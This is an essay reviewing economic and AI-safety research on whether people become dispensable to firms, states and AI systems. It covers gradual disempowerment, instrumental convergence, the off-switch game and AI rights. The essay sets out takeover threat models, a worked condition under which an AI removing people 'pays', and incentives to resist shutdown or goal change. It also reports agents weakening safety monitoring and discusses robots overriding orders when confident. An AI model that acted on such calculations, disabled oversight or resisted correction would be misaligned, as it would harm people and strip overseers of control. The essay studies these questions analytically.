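In Restrepo's model, machines always have more work to do. Luis Garicano (2025) asks what happens if they don't in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. In Garicano's model, a solved problem is worth 1, and an AI system solves some share of the problems it tries. People differ in how many they can solve.

Garicano concludes that people would lose their economic usefulness, as horses did, only if three conditions hold at once. AI must be autonomous, so that no problem needs a person to approve the answer, take responsibility or do something physical. There must be more computing power than there are problems to use it on. And it must cost too much to define new tasks, which includes specifying the job, supplying data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Otherwise, firms would create more tasks until they had used up the spare computing power.

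Suppose the AI solves 80% of problems. If a new task costs 0.5 to define, a firm that gives it to the AI gets back 0.8 on average, so it will pay up to 0.3 for the computing power:

| Cost of defining a task | Value of computing power per task | What happens to people less able than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | They have work, because they save computing power |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | They have work, but for less pay |
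| 0.9 | 0 | They lose their work |

At 0.9, nobody creates new tasks, because each would lose money. There are more machines than problems, so some machines sit unused and the price of computing power falls to zero. People who can solve problems the AI can't still have work, but most of the income goes to whoever owns the existing problems, in the sense that a hospital might own its patients' cases.

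The 0.3 also limits wages, because a firm won't pay a less able person more than that for a task it could give to the AI. It will pay her less if she needs the AI's help. If tasks cost 0.79 to define, she would still have work but earn at most 0.01 per task. People could therefore earn too little to live on even if not all three of Garicano's conditions are met.

If AI isn't autonomous, however, every task needs a person, and when computing power is plentiful all the income goes to labour. Garicano gives the example of radiology. AI beat radiologists on some tests in 2017, but by 2025 demand for radiologists and their pay had reached record highs. Legal liability and the variety of real cases kept a person involved in each one. AI that was better at specifying and checking tasks would make new tasks cheaper to define, which protects workers in this model, but it would also depend less on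 people.

A more recent model, in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), quantifies the difference between having work and being willing to do it. It considers 14 coders, writers and coordinators who can each get 0.25 by not working. When AI roughly matches the average person, all 14 keep their jobs, but pay for coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90. When AI surpasses everyone at both coding and writing, pay for these two groups falls to 0.39, which is still better than 0.25. The paper then raises the payoff from not working to 1 and lets AI systems get better at working together. Eventually, firms made up only of AI undercut firms made up only of people, and the number of coders and writers in work drops from 12 to zero. For a worker with no other income, the cost of living sets a similar minimum for acceptable pay. The examples are illustrative and are not meant as forecasts.

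### Are people like horses?

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that people are not like the horses that engines replaced. On this account, engines beat horses by roughly the same margin at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in, but AI's lead over people will vary from task to task. People can also use new technology, which horses can't. And people own the machines, so they can spend the profits on things that other people make.

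The claim about engines doesn't fit the history. The first petrol tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, and the first general-purpose model that could arrived in 1924, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). In 1940, about four in five American farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. The animals and machines had different strengths, and farmers used both for decades while the machines improved.

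The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from 26.7 million in 1918 to under three million in 1960. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a government report (Csorba, 1959), gives similar figures of almost 26 million in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958. By then most of the remaining animals did very little work. About two-thirds of the farms that still worked them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year.

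Cheaper feed didn't save horses, because feed was only part of what it took to keep them. Smith thinks that land in cities and the time people spent caring for them mattered more. Olmstead and Rhode's figures support the point about time. By 1944, tractors were saving American farms about 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with the years around 1920, and 760 million of those hours had gone to looking after animals. Growing feed for horses and mules also took 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960, and farmers could use the difference to grow food for people.

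Critics of Tabarrok make much the same argument about AI. Raising and training a worker takes about twenty years, while copying an AI system takes minutes, so wherever people have an advantage, suppliers can add AI until the price of that work falls. If an AI could do a person's work on 10 watts, the roughly 100 watts that a human body uses could run ten of them. In reply to Tabarrok's earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, one commenter argued that it would make more sense to use the resources that keep people alive for more AI labour. Today's AI systems need far more than 10 watts, so this argument is about possible future systems.

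The ability to use tools is a better defence, but investors can choose to fund machines that need no people instead of tools for workers. The economist Philip Trammell gives an example in which investors divide their money between the two. If the machines become four times as productive and a third of the income from human-staffed work goes to the owners of its equipment, investors move so much money into the machines that wages halve. To keep wages steady, technology that makes workers more productive would have to become twice as good in the same period, so it must keep improving but can do so more slowly than the machines.

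The clearest difference between people and horses is that people can own assets. A horse whose work was worth less than its upkeep had no savings to live on. Epoch AI stresses that people could live well on wages below subsistence if they also had dividends, government support or charity. Trammell expects most people's income to eventually come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stay high. How secure that income would be depends partly on politics.

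Even for horses, losing their work didn't usually mean slaughter at first. Of the animals that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, though Csorba reports that the figure had reached 49% by 1956. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor and didn't replace them. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so their numbers don't depend on an employer in that way. In 1999, the United States still had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918. Nearly all of them were for recreation, and their owners wanted a horse, much as a football crowd wants human players.

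Restrepo's calculation leaves out the resources needed to keep people alive. Suppose people add 0.1% to the economy's output but use land and energy that could run enough machines to add 0.2%. Output would then rise by about 0.1% if they were gone. A wage too low to live on is a sign that the resources a person needs would produce more without her. Until wages fall that low, people are still useful at the margin, even though growth no longer depends on them. After that, they are friction if the goal is to produce as much as possible, but an economy run for people's benefit would gain nothing by starving them to raise output.

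## Would companies and governments take people out of decisions?

Individual companies and governments decide whether to keep a particular person, and each looks mainly at its own costs and benefits. So even if no AI system is trying to remove people, a company can profit from dismissing someone whose work is worth far more than her pay, when most of that value goes to people outside the company.

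### The price of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model of this problem. In the model, AI work keeps getting cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Checking it doesn't, because that takes people, and the cost of a check is

expert's pay × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

Checking a result can take anywhere from milliseconds, when a compiler reports some programming errors, to years, when a venture capitalist waits to learn whether an investment was sound. An experienced expert can often predict the result without waiting, but charges more. If experts' pay rises faster than their speed, each check gets more expensive. As AI agents take on longer tasks, more of their work falls into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where it is cheap to produce but too expensive to check.

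Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use such work unchecked, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Suppose a firm sells contracts drafted by an AI system. Two in every 100 contain a mistake that will eventually cost somebody $5,000. A lawyer who charges $40 per contract would catch 80% of the mistakes. The firm expects to pay only a tenth of the losses, since few customers will trace them back to the draft:

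| Average cost per contract | Unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's check | $0 | $40 |
| Losses from mistakes | $100 | $20 |
| Total for everyone | $100 | $60 |
| Total for the firm | $10 | $42 |

Skipping the lawyer's check saves the firm $32 per contract and costs everyone else $72. The lawyer is friction to a firm that only wants profit, even though she is well worth her fee when everyone's costs are counted. A firm that kept her anyway would have to charge more than its rivals for contracts that look the same.

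The firm would have a reason to keep her if it had to pay more than half of the losses. But if the AI improved until only one contract in 200 contained a mistake, she would cost $40 and prevent only $20 of losses. Even a firm that had to pay all of the losses would then save money without her.

### Losing the people who can check

If checking is the limit on useful output, it should become very valuable. The more work AI produces, the more an extra hour of checking is worth, as with the task machines couldn't yet do in the invented economy. Catalini and colleagues therefore reply to Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* that "humans will indeed be missed".

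They partly assume this result. Once a computer can perform a check, such as testing code, they reclassify it as ordinary production, so the checking that remains is human by definition. They also count no benefit from unchecked work. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 units of work, people can check only 600, and the systems are 75% aligned with what people want. By the model's formulas, 600 units are useful, 100 are harmful and the other 300 add nothing, even though they are fine. If most unchecked work is fine in practice, human checking is worth less than the model implies.

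Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work alongside experts. When AI takes over that work, each company saves money by hiring fewer juniors, and years later there are fewer experts for anyone to hire, a pattern called the "Missing Junior Loop". As evidence, they cite Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting with it. This fits the predicted fall in junior hiring, but a shortage of experts would take much longer to appear. Simulated practice might also replace some of the lost experience, as flight simulators do for pilots.

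Experts may meanwhile be training their own replacements. When the lawyer corrects a draft, the firm can record her correction, use it to train the next model, and then rely on her less. Refusing to cooperate wouldn't help her much if another lawyer would sell the same corrections. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". It lowers her pay, while the Missing Junior Loop raises it by making new experts scarce.

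A company could also have one AI system check another. This costs little, but Catalini and colleagues assume that the two would share most of their blind spots. An automatic checker with different blind spots would leave the lawyer fewer errors to catch.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem from single firms to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the total, so companies depend on people to make things and to buy them. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced. That gives even a dictator some reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.

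The best evidence for this comes from states that depend on income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments rely less on their citizens' taxes and have less need to listen to them. The pattern has exceptions. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still needs its workers.

Competition could remove the need for people almost everywhere. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Governments might come to see human decisions as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". This is Fumento's argument, except that here an institution removes the people. People would also lose some of their ability to resist, because a strike achieves little when machines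 can do the work, and automated police don't refuse orders.

At first, people might lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People might live well on dividends and government payments in an economy that increasingly served the needs of AI systems.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even basic needs. AI systems could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which would push up the price of necessities, presumably including food. If a household's income doubled from $50,000 to $100,000 while the cost of its necessities rose from $20,000 to $120,000, it could no longer afford them, even if entertainment had become almost free. Suppliers might also stop making some goods for people once people accounted for very little of their sales. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction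 without anyone planning it.

They quote a similar scenario that the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published in 2023. In it, automated companies prefer to deal with one another because it is faster, and they eventually form a closed "production web" that needs people neither as workers nor as customers. The scenario adds a reason why people's spending as consumers might not protect them, since the companies can survive by selling to one another. To outlast people, the web would have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. In 2024, Critch personally estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

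Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay *The Intelligence Curse* is more about the people at the top. Like a government that gets its income from oil, people who get theirs from AI would have little reason to invest in everyone else. A few people could therefore end up with nearly all the power without seizing it.

### Who would own the machines?

A critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that power concentrating in a few people is much more likely than everyone losing it. If AI systems earn no wages, the income they generate goes to their owners, who are people. If AI systems did earn money, competition between copies might keep their pay close to the cost of running them, and governments could tax it at more than 50%. The critic also doubts that competition would push AI systems to own property, since a person who lets an AI manage her property without interfering can compete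 just as well. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all people would lose power. But rich people could still price those who own nothing out of land and energy, just as machines could.

Even owners might not be safe. Property is only worth having while a state enforces the owner's rights, and wealth from the old economy may not bring power in the new one. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its early advantage. Owners can also lose control of things that are still theirs in name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide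 what it collects or how the government spends it. English kings lost that control partly because their opponents beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, which looks more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

The critic finds it especially hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to make a deal. Defenders of the argument reply that such people often serve their institutions more than they control them. Some might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for life and AI takes over afterwards.

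The critic adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is well aligned and makes better decisions than they do. That is a fair point about removing people from a process, but it is less reassuring about control, which depends on whether people could take the decisions back.

Kulveit argues in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that states, the economy and culture would all be losing their need for people at the same time. This weakens the common and reasonable hope that one will correct another, with states regulating the economy or culture influencing states. If everyone lived on state benefits, for example, the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. The links between these systems could also help people, if voters taxed AI companies before the companies gained much political influence. The critic expects there to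 be time for this because the change would be gradual.

### Laws and habits that keep people in place

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output, bring it to a safe stop, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists a further requirement, that they understand what the system can and can't do. A regulator can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to confirm that a supervisor worn down by hundreds of approvals would press it in time.

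These requirements don't apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the law lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, the law won't generally require a person to approve each decision. Biometric identification is an exception. As *EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control.

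Legal risk can give a company its own reason to keep people. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a scoring system for deciding which jobs a bank should automate. They work at Santander's AI laboratory, but the system isn't the bank's official policy. It scores the risk that automating a job would lose unwritten knowledge, weaken resilience, create legal exposure or damage public trust. In their examples, a person still supervises British loan approvals because of the legal exposure, and branch advisers still make the decisions because customers expect to deal with a person. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have supported automating all the jobs they tested. The jobs are simplified profiles, so the results don't show what banks do, but they do show that a rational company might keep a supervisor only because the law requires one, even if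 the supervisor adds nothing to accuracy.

Slow organisational change also protects people, even if nobody intends it to. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it transforms society. Regulation, professional norms, inertia and political opposition slow that transformation. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials.

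Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical work. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, despite doing well in its developer's tests. The example supports their case for caution, but it also shows that hospitals sometimes adopt a tool before anyone has checked it properly.

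Inertia can keep people in their jobs whether or not they are helpful. It may save the job of a lawyer whose checks prevent large losses, or of a driver who crashes more often than the machine would. Kapoor and colleagues themselves criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want institutions to reform, which would remove some of the delay that now keeps people in place.

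### When competition removes people who help

Competition between companies tends to remove people who add cost without improving the product. It removes helpful people mainly when those who benefit from their work can't or won't pay for it. A hospital that dispenses the wrong drugs may lose patients and lawsuits, so it has a reason to keep a pharmacist who catches enough errors. The contract firm has less reason to keep its lawyer, because its customers can't see what she does for them.

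A company can learn even from mistakes that take time to show up if it pays for them itself. Catalini and colleagues cite the American property company Zillow, whose pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses. Zillow had bought the houses, so it took the losses, and it closed that business in 2021. Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they do to others as well. Catalini and colleagues want standard incident reporting and auditable records of what AI systems do, so that insurers can price the risk. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its value.

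Competition over speed can also push people out of decisions when their involvement helps. A trading firm that has a person review every order will often miss the price, even if this would make the whole market more stable. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading and one large sell order severely disrupted trading in American shares within minutes. Regulators responded by requiring automatic pauses when a share's price moves too sharply. The pause applies to everyone, so no firm falls behind by waiting, and people get a few minutes to find out what is happening.

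Rival states have no regulator that can make them pause for human review. Suppose two countries each have an AI system that detects incoming missiles and recommends a response. Human review would catch most false alarms, and both countries would be safer if they kept it. But each may fear that the other has dropped the review and could strike while its own officers are still deciding. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they announced no way to verify compliance. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive a first strike can wait for a human decision even if its rival doesn't. A ship under attack from a swarm of drones has no time to wait, so its commander may have to let the system fire without review, even if a person would have spotted an airliner among the drones.

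## Would an AI system itself have reason to remove people?

A company that dismisses its lawyer wants to save her fee, and a commander who skips human review wants to fire in time. An AI system with its own goals might have other reasons to remove people, but not needing them isn't a reason to do so. In his RealClearMarkets column, Fumento calls people friction but sees no obvious use in exterminating them, and both claims could be true. Most city dwellers have no use for pigeons but never think of getting rid of them. A farmer whose grain the pigeons eat does think about it, but may decide that it would cost more than the grain is worth.

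### What removal would have to gain

For a system that weighs costs against benefits, removing people pays only if

interference avoided + resources gained > value people provide + cost and risk of removing them

Interference is anything people do that hinders the system's goal, from slow approvals to switching it off. The resources are the land, energy and materials that people use. The value people provide includes their work and any part they have in the goal itself. For example, removing the residents of a nursing home would defeat the goal of keeping them comfortable, but it would serve the goal of minimising complaints.

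Suppose that people's interference costs a system 5 units and that their land and energy would be worth 10. Their work is worth 100, and removing them would cost 20, including the risk of failure:

| | Gain from removal | Loss from removal | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system depends on people | 15 | 120 | No |
| The system is self-sufficient | 15 | 20 | No |
| It is self-sufficient and removal costs only 8 | 15 | 8 | Yes |

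Self-sufficiency lowers only the value people provide to an AI system. In this example, it takes away the main reason to keep people but gives the system no additional reason to remove them.

Whether an AI system would have reason to remove people also depends on the kind of removal. A system that took control of people without killing them could avoid most of their interference and keep their work. The main further gain from killing them would be the resources they use. A system that still needed people for physical work might therefore have reason to seize control long before it had any reason to kill.

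### Goals that help with other goals

The usual argument that AI systems would act against people starts from instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. Omohundro called these "drives" because they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

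Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might want only to calculate digits of π. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue the same few intermediate goals, because these would help with a wide range of final goals. For example, more computers would let the system calculate more digits.

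In a 2014 book, Bostrom applied this to people, who might threaten such a system and are also made of matter it could use. Those are the two gains in the removal condition. But the argument covers the losses in much less detail, and several philosophers have objected to it for that reason.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) points out that something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. A system whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to develop new technology.

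Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that it would hardly have to give anything up. Gallow answers that a cost is whatever an agent would rather avoid, so nobody can say that a system's costs are low without knowing what it wants. This seems too strong. For most goals, a system that can get something in a minute instead of a year gives up less of what it could otherwise have done with the time.

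Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically.

An argument that AI systems will cause a catastrophe depends on the last claim, but most of the evidence supports only the claim about usefulness. Thorstad agrees that money is useful for many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he had no chance of getting caught, because other people, fairness and the law also matter. Supporting the last claim would require showing that AI systems will care so little about what happens to people that they would accept a catastrophe in exchange for power.

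### Counting possible goals

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to state the argument mathematically. They proved that keeping options open is better for most goals, in a particular sense of "most". Suppose a system has 100 possible final states, one of which is being switched off. If someone assigns a different value to each state at random, being switched off will be the best state only one time in 100. The other 99 times, the system does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such systems would also tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

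Thorstad objects that this kind of counting also leads to implausible conclusions. Suppose the developers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a set of 1,000 harmless states that the system can never leave, in each of which it counts sheep in a slightly different way. Dreamland now contains 1,000 of the 1,099 states, so by the same reasoning about nine in ten systems would choose to count sheep forever. If so, developers could easily remove the danger by adding Dreamland. A sensible system would probably treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

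The theorem also treats goals that training would never produce as just as likely as any others. Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Shuffling the values of those four outcomes would rank a crime highest three times out of four, but that doesn't mean Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Developers don't choose an AI system's goals by shuffling values either. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it leaves open how reliably training produces the goals developers intend.

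Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are random, but finds that this would bias its choices in only three ways: towards options that leave less to chance, that keep its desires as they are, and that lead to more choices later. To illustrate the third, suppose a system can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, which arrive one a day. If it values the five at random, today's prize is its favourite one time in five, so it waits 80% of the time.

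A preference for more choices can work against survival. Gallow imagines a system that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and that gets the same choice again each time it survives a round. A system with random desires would probably play, because playing may lead to many more choices while stopping ends the game.

It is also unclear what these biases would mean for people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the result of trying to remove them could depend on how they responded, which would leave a great deal to chance. People might threaten the system's goals or help it achieve them. Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

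A system's bias towards keeping its desires is the most worrying, because developers who find a fault in its goals will want to correct it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Even if they are right, a system that wants as many paperclips as possible can foresee that there will be fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has some reason to resist the change.

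### When power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more probable. If one position offers everything another does and something extra, an agent whose goals are unknown is more likely than not to choose the first, and it may give something up or take some risk to get there.

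Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every such choice without information about the agent's goals. An agent that is happy with almost any outcome mainly wants to be able to prevent a few disasters, while one that is happy with almost none wants to be able to bring about the rare outcome it values. The two may choose differently even though both seek power.

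The argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless seeking it has very large downsides or their prospects without it are already very good. The argument has little predictive value if many powerful agents keep one another in check. A system that could easily overpower everyone has less to lose by trying, so it is more worrying than one that has merely stopped needing people.

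Tarsney also responds to Gallow's point about likelihood, arguing that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". But the model doesn't show that the chance is that high, because it assumes no knowledge of the agent's goals, which developers have some influence over.

One agent can gain power without taking it from another. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other suggestion, so each has complete power over the order and nobody loses by it. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. Whether an AI system would try to take power from people therefore depends on how far its goals differ from theirs.

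### How different would its goals have to be?

In Thorstad's example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The dangerous systems are those that give far too little weight to people's loss of control, or that value something else so much that it outweighs everything people would lose.

Training has produced the wrong goals before. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomato plants as possible learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them.

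Thorstad replies that many of the real examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. To illustrate, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

This shows that the model knew the right answer, but not that a system with real power would act on it. As Thorstad admits, a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly announce its plans, so it would give the same reply. Agents' actions are better evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. It said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The agents could have done this without wanting power over people, but the disclosure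 suggests that knowing what people would approve of isn't enough to make an agent leave human oversight alone.

### A machine that wants what the person wants

People can be friction even when their goals don't conflict with the AI system's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a machine whose goal is to do whatever is best for a particular person, but which is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

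Suppose the action would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. She knows which it is, the machine doesn't, and switching off is worth 0:

| What the machine does | Average value to her |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Acts without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Asks first | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

Asking is worth an extra 4 because she stops the action whenever it would harm her. The machine has no reason to disable its off switch, since she would use it only when that served the machine's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and is better when the action might be either good or bad for her.

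Now suppose the machine has learned more about her and is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting alone is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 on average and asking is worth 9.9, so her answer adds only 0.2. The original game leaves out the effect of delay. If waiting for her answer lowers the payoff by 1, asking still wins when the machine is 80% sure, by 7 to 4. At 99%, acting alone wins by 9.7 to 8.9, so she has become friction to the machine.

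In this example, asking prevents an average loss of 20 times the probability of harm. If the delay causes a loss of 1, asking stops being worthwhile once that probability falls below 5%. This can happen even when the machine's goals match hers exactly, and if its probabilities are right, she would tell it not to ask. The machine removes her from one decision for her own benefit, which gives it no reason to stop her from taking later decisions back, let alone to harm her.

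A machine with a goal of its own may learn nothing useful from a person's decision to switch it off. If its only goal is to calculate digits of π, her decision is no evidence of whether its digits are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the person's choice is unrelated to the value of the machine's action, asking her is never better than choosing the best of the other two options, which are acting without asking and switching itself off. Uncertainty about what people want therefore gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch working only if its goal is to give them what they want.

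The game also assumes that the machine can learn what she wants only from her use of the switch. If it could learn this by observing people instead, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then choose for itself. Developers could try to make the machine ask more often by giving it more doubt about what she wants than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the machine less useful, especially when it has many options.

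### When people or machines make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show her a big red off switch. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is unlikely to know when something is wrong.

Suppose the person in the example makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. When the machine is only 80% sure, asking her is worth 6.8 and acting alone is worth 4, so asking is still much better. When it is 99% sure, asking is worth about 8.9 and acting alone 9.7, so asking her makes the result worse even if she answers instantly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

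*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot uses her orders to estimate her preferences, then decides whether to obey. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that does this as well as possible will do better for her on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. Once it has learned her preferences, it follows an order only if the order is the best choice.

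This assumes the robot has the right list of things she might care about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose list left some out disobeyed too often, and could do worse than if it had always followed orders. A robot with irrelevant items on its list was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

For example, a cleaning robot might account for speed and cost but not noise. Its owner orders the slow, quiet setting because the baby is asleep. The robot treats this as a mistake and chooses the fast, loud setting, which it calculates she would prefer. It is trying to help, but it has mistaken useful information for interference. In the removal condition, such a robot would overestimate what it gains by ignoring her and underestimate what she provides. A more capable robot with the same omission might be better at getting around her objections.

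Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice that its list of what a person might care about is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, but considers each one separately and checks whether its best estimate of the person's preferences would have led it to do the same thing. If the list is complete, the robot should almost always be able to make sense of a single order. If it often can't, it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when the list was incomplete and did no harm when it was complete.

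Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. An obedient robot will carry out some bad orders, but obeying is still better when the robot can't easily tell a bad order from a good one it doesn't understand.

### Could peace pay better?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to avoid violence if AI systems end up with goals that conflict with people's. They argue that present law would probably trap both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. People would have reason to switch off a system that might overpower them, and the system would have reason to strike first to prevent that.

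Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that corporations have, so that the systems could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wronged them. They argue that these rights would let people and AI systems make repeated small trades that benefit both. An attacker would then lose all the trades it could have made later.

In the removal condition, trade increases the value people provide. An invented example shows how much that might achieve with a self-sufficient AI system. The system can produce 10 units a year on its own. If it attacked people and won, their land and energy would let it produce another 6, but if it lost, it would be left with nothing. An attack therefore pays when the chance of winning, multiplied by 16, is greater than 10 plus the yearly gain from trade:

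| Yearly gain from trade with people | Chance of winning above which an attack pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% |
| 1 | about 69% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 7 | never |

Trade makes the system more cautious, but a system certain to win would still attack unless trade were worth more than 6. People may find it hard to offer that much. Even if comparative advantage left them with something to sell, their work could be worth less than the resources that keep them alive. Renting out their land and energy wouldn't make up the difference, because the system could seize both instead of paying rent. People would need to offer something a victor couldn't take, such as work that depends on their willing cooperation.

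Rights might do more good by protecting the system from being switched off. Suppose trade is worth 4, but there is a 30% chance that people will switch the system off immediately if it keeps the peace. Peace is then worth only 70% of 14, or 9.8, and attacking is the better option for the system if its chance of winning is above about 61%, compared with 87.5% without that risk. A law that people reliably obeyed could remove much of the risk, but they would have to give up some of their freedom to switch the system off. That could be a serious mistake if the system's goals were dangerous.

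Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore looks most promising for systems that still need people or can't be confident of winning a conflict with them. But property rights would also let AI systems build up wealth over time. They could then outbid people for land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without attacking anyone or breaking a contract.

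## What evidence would tell friction from usefulness?

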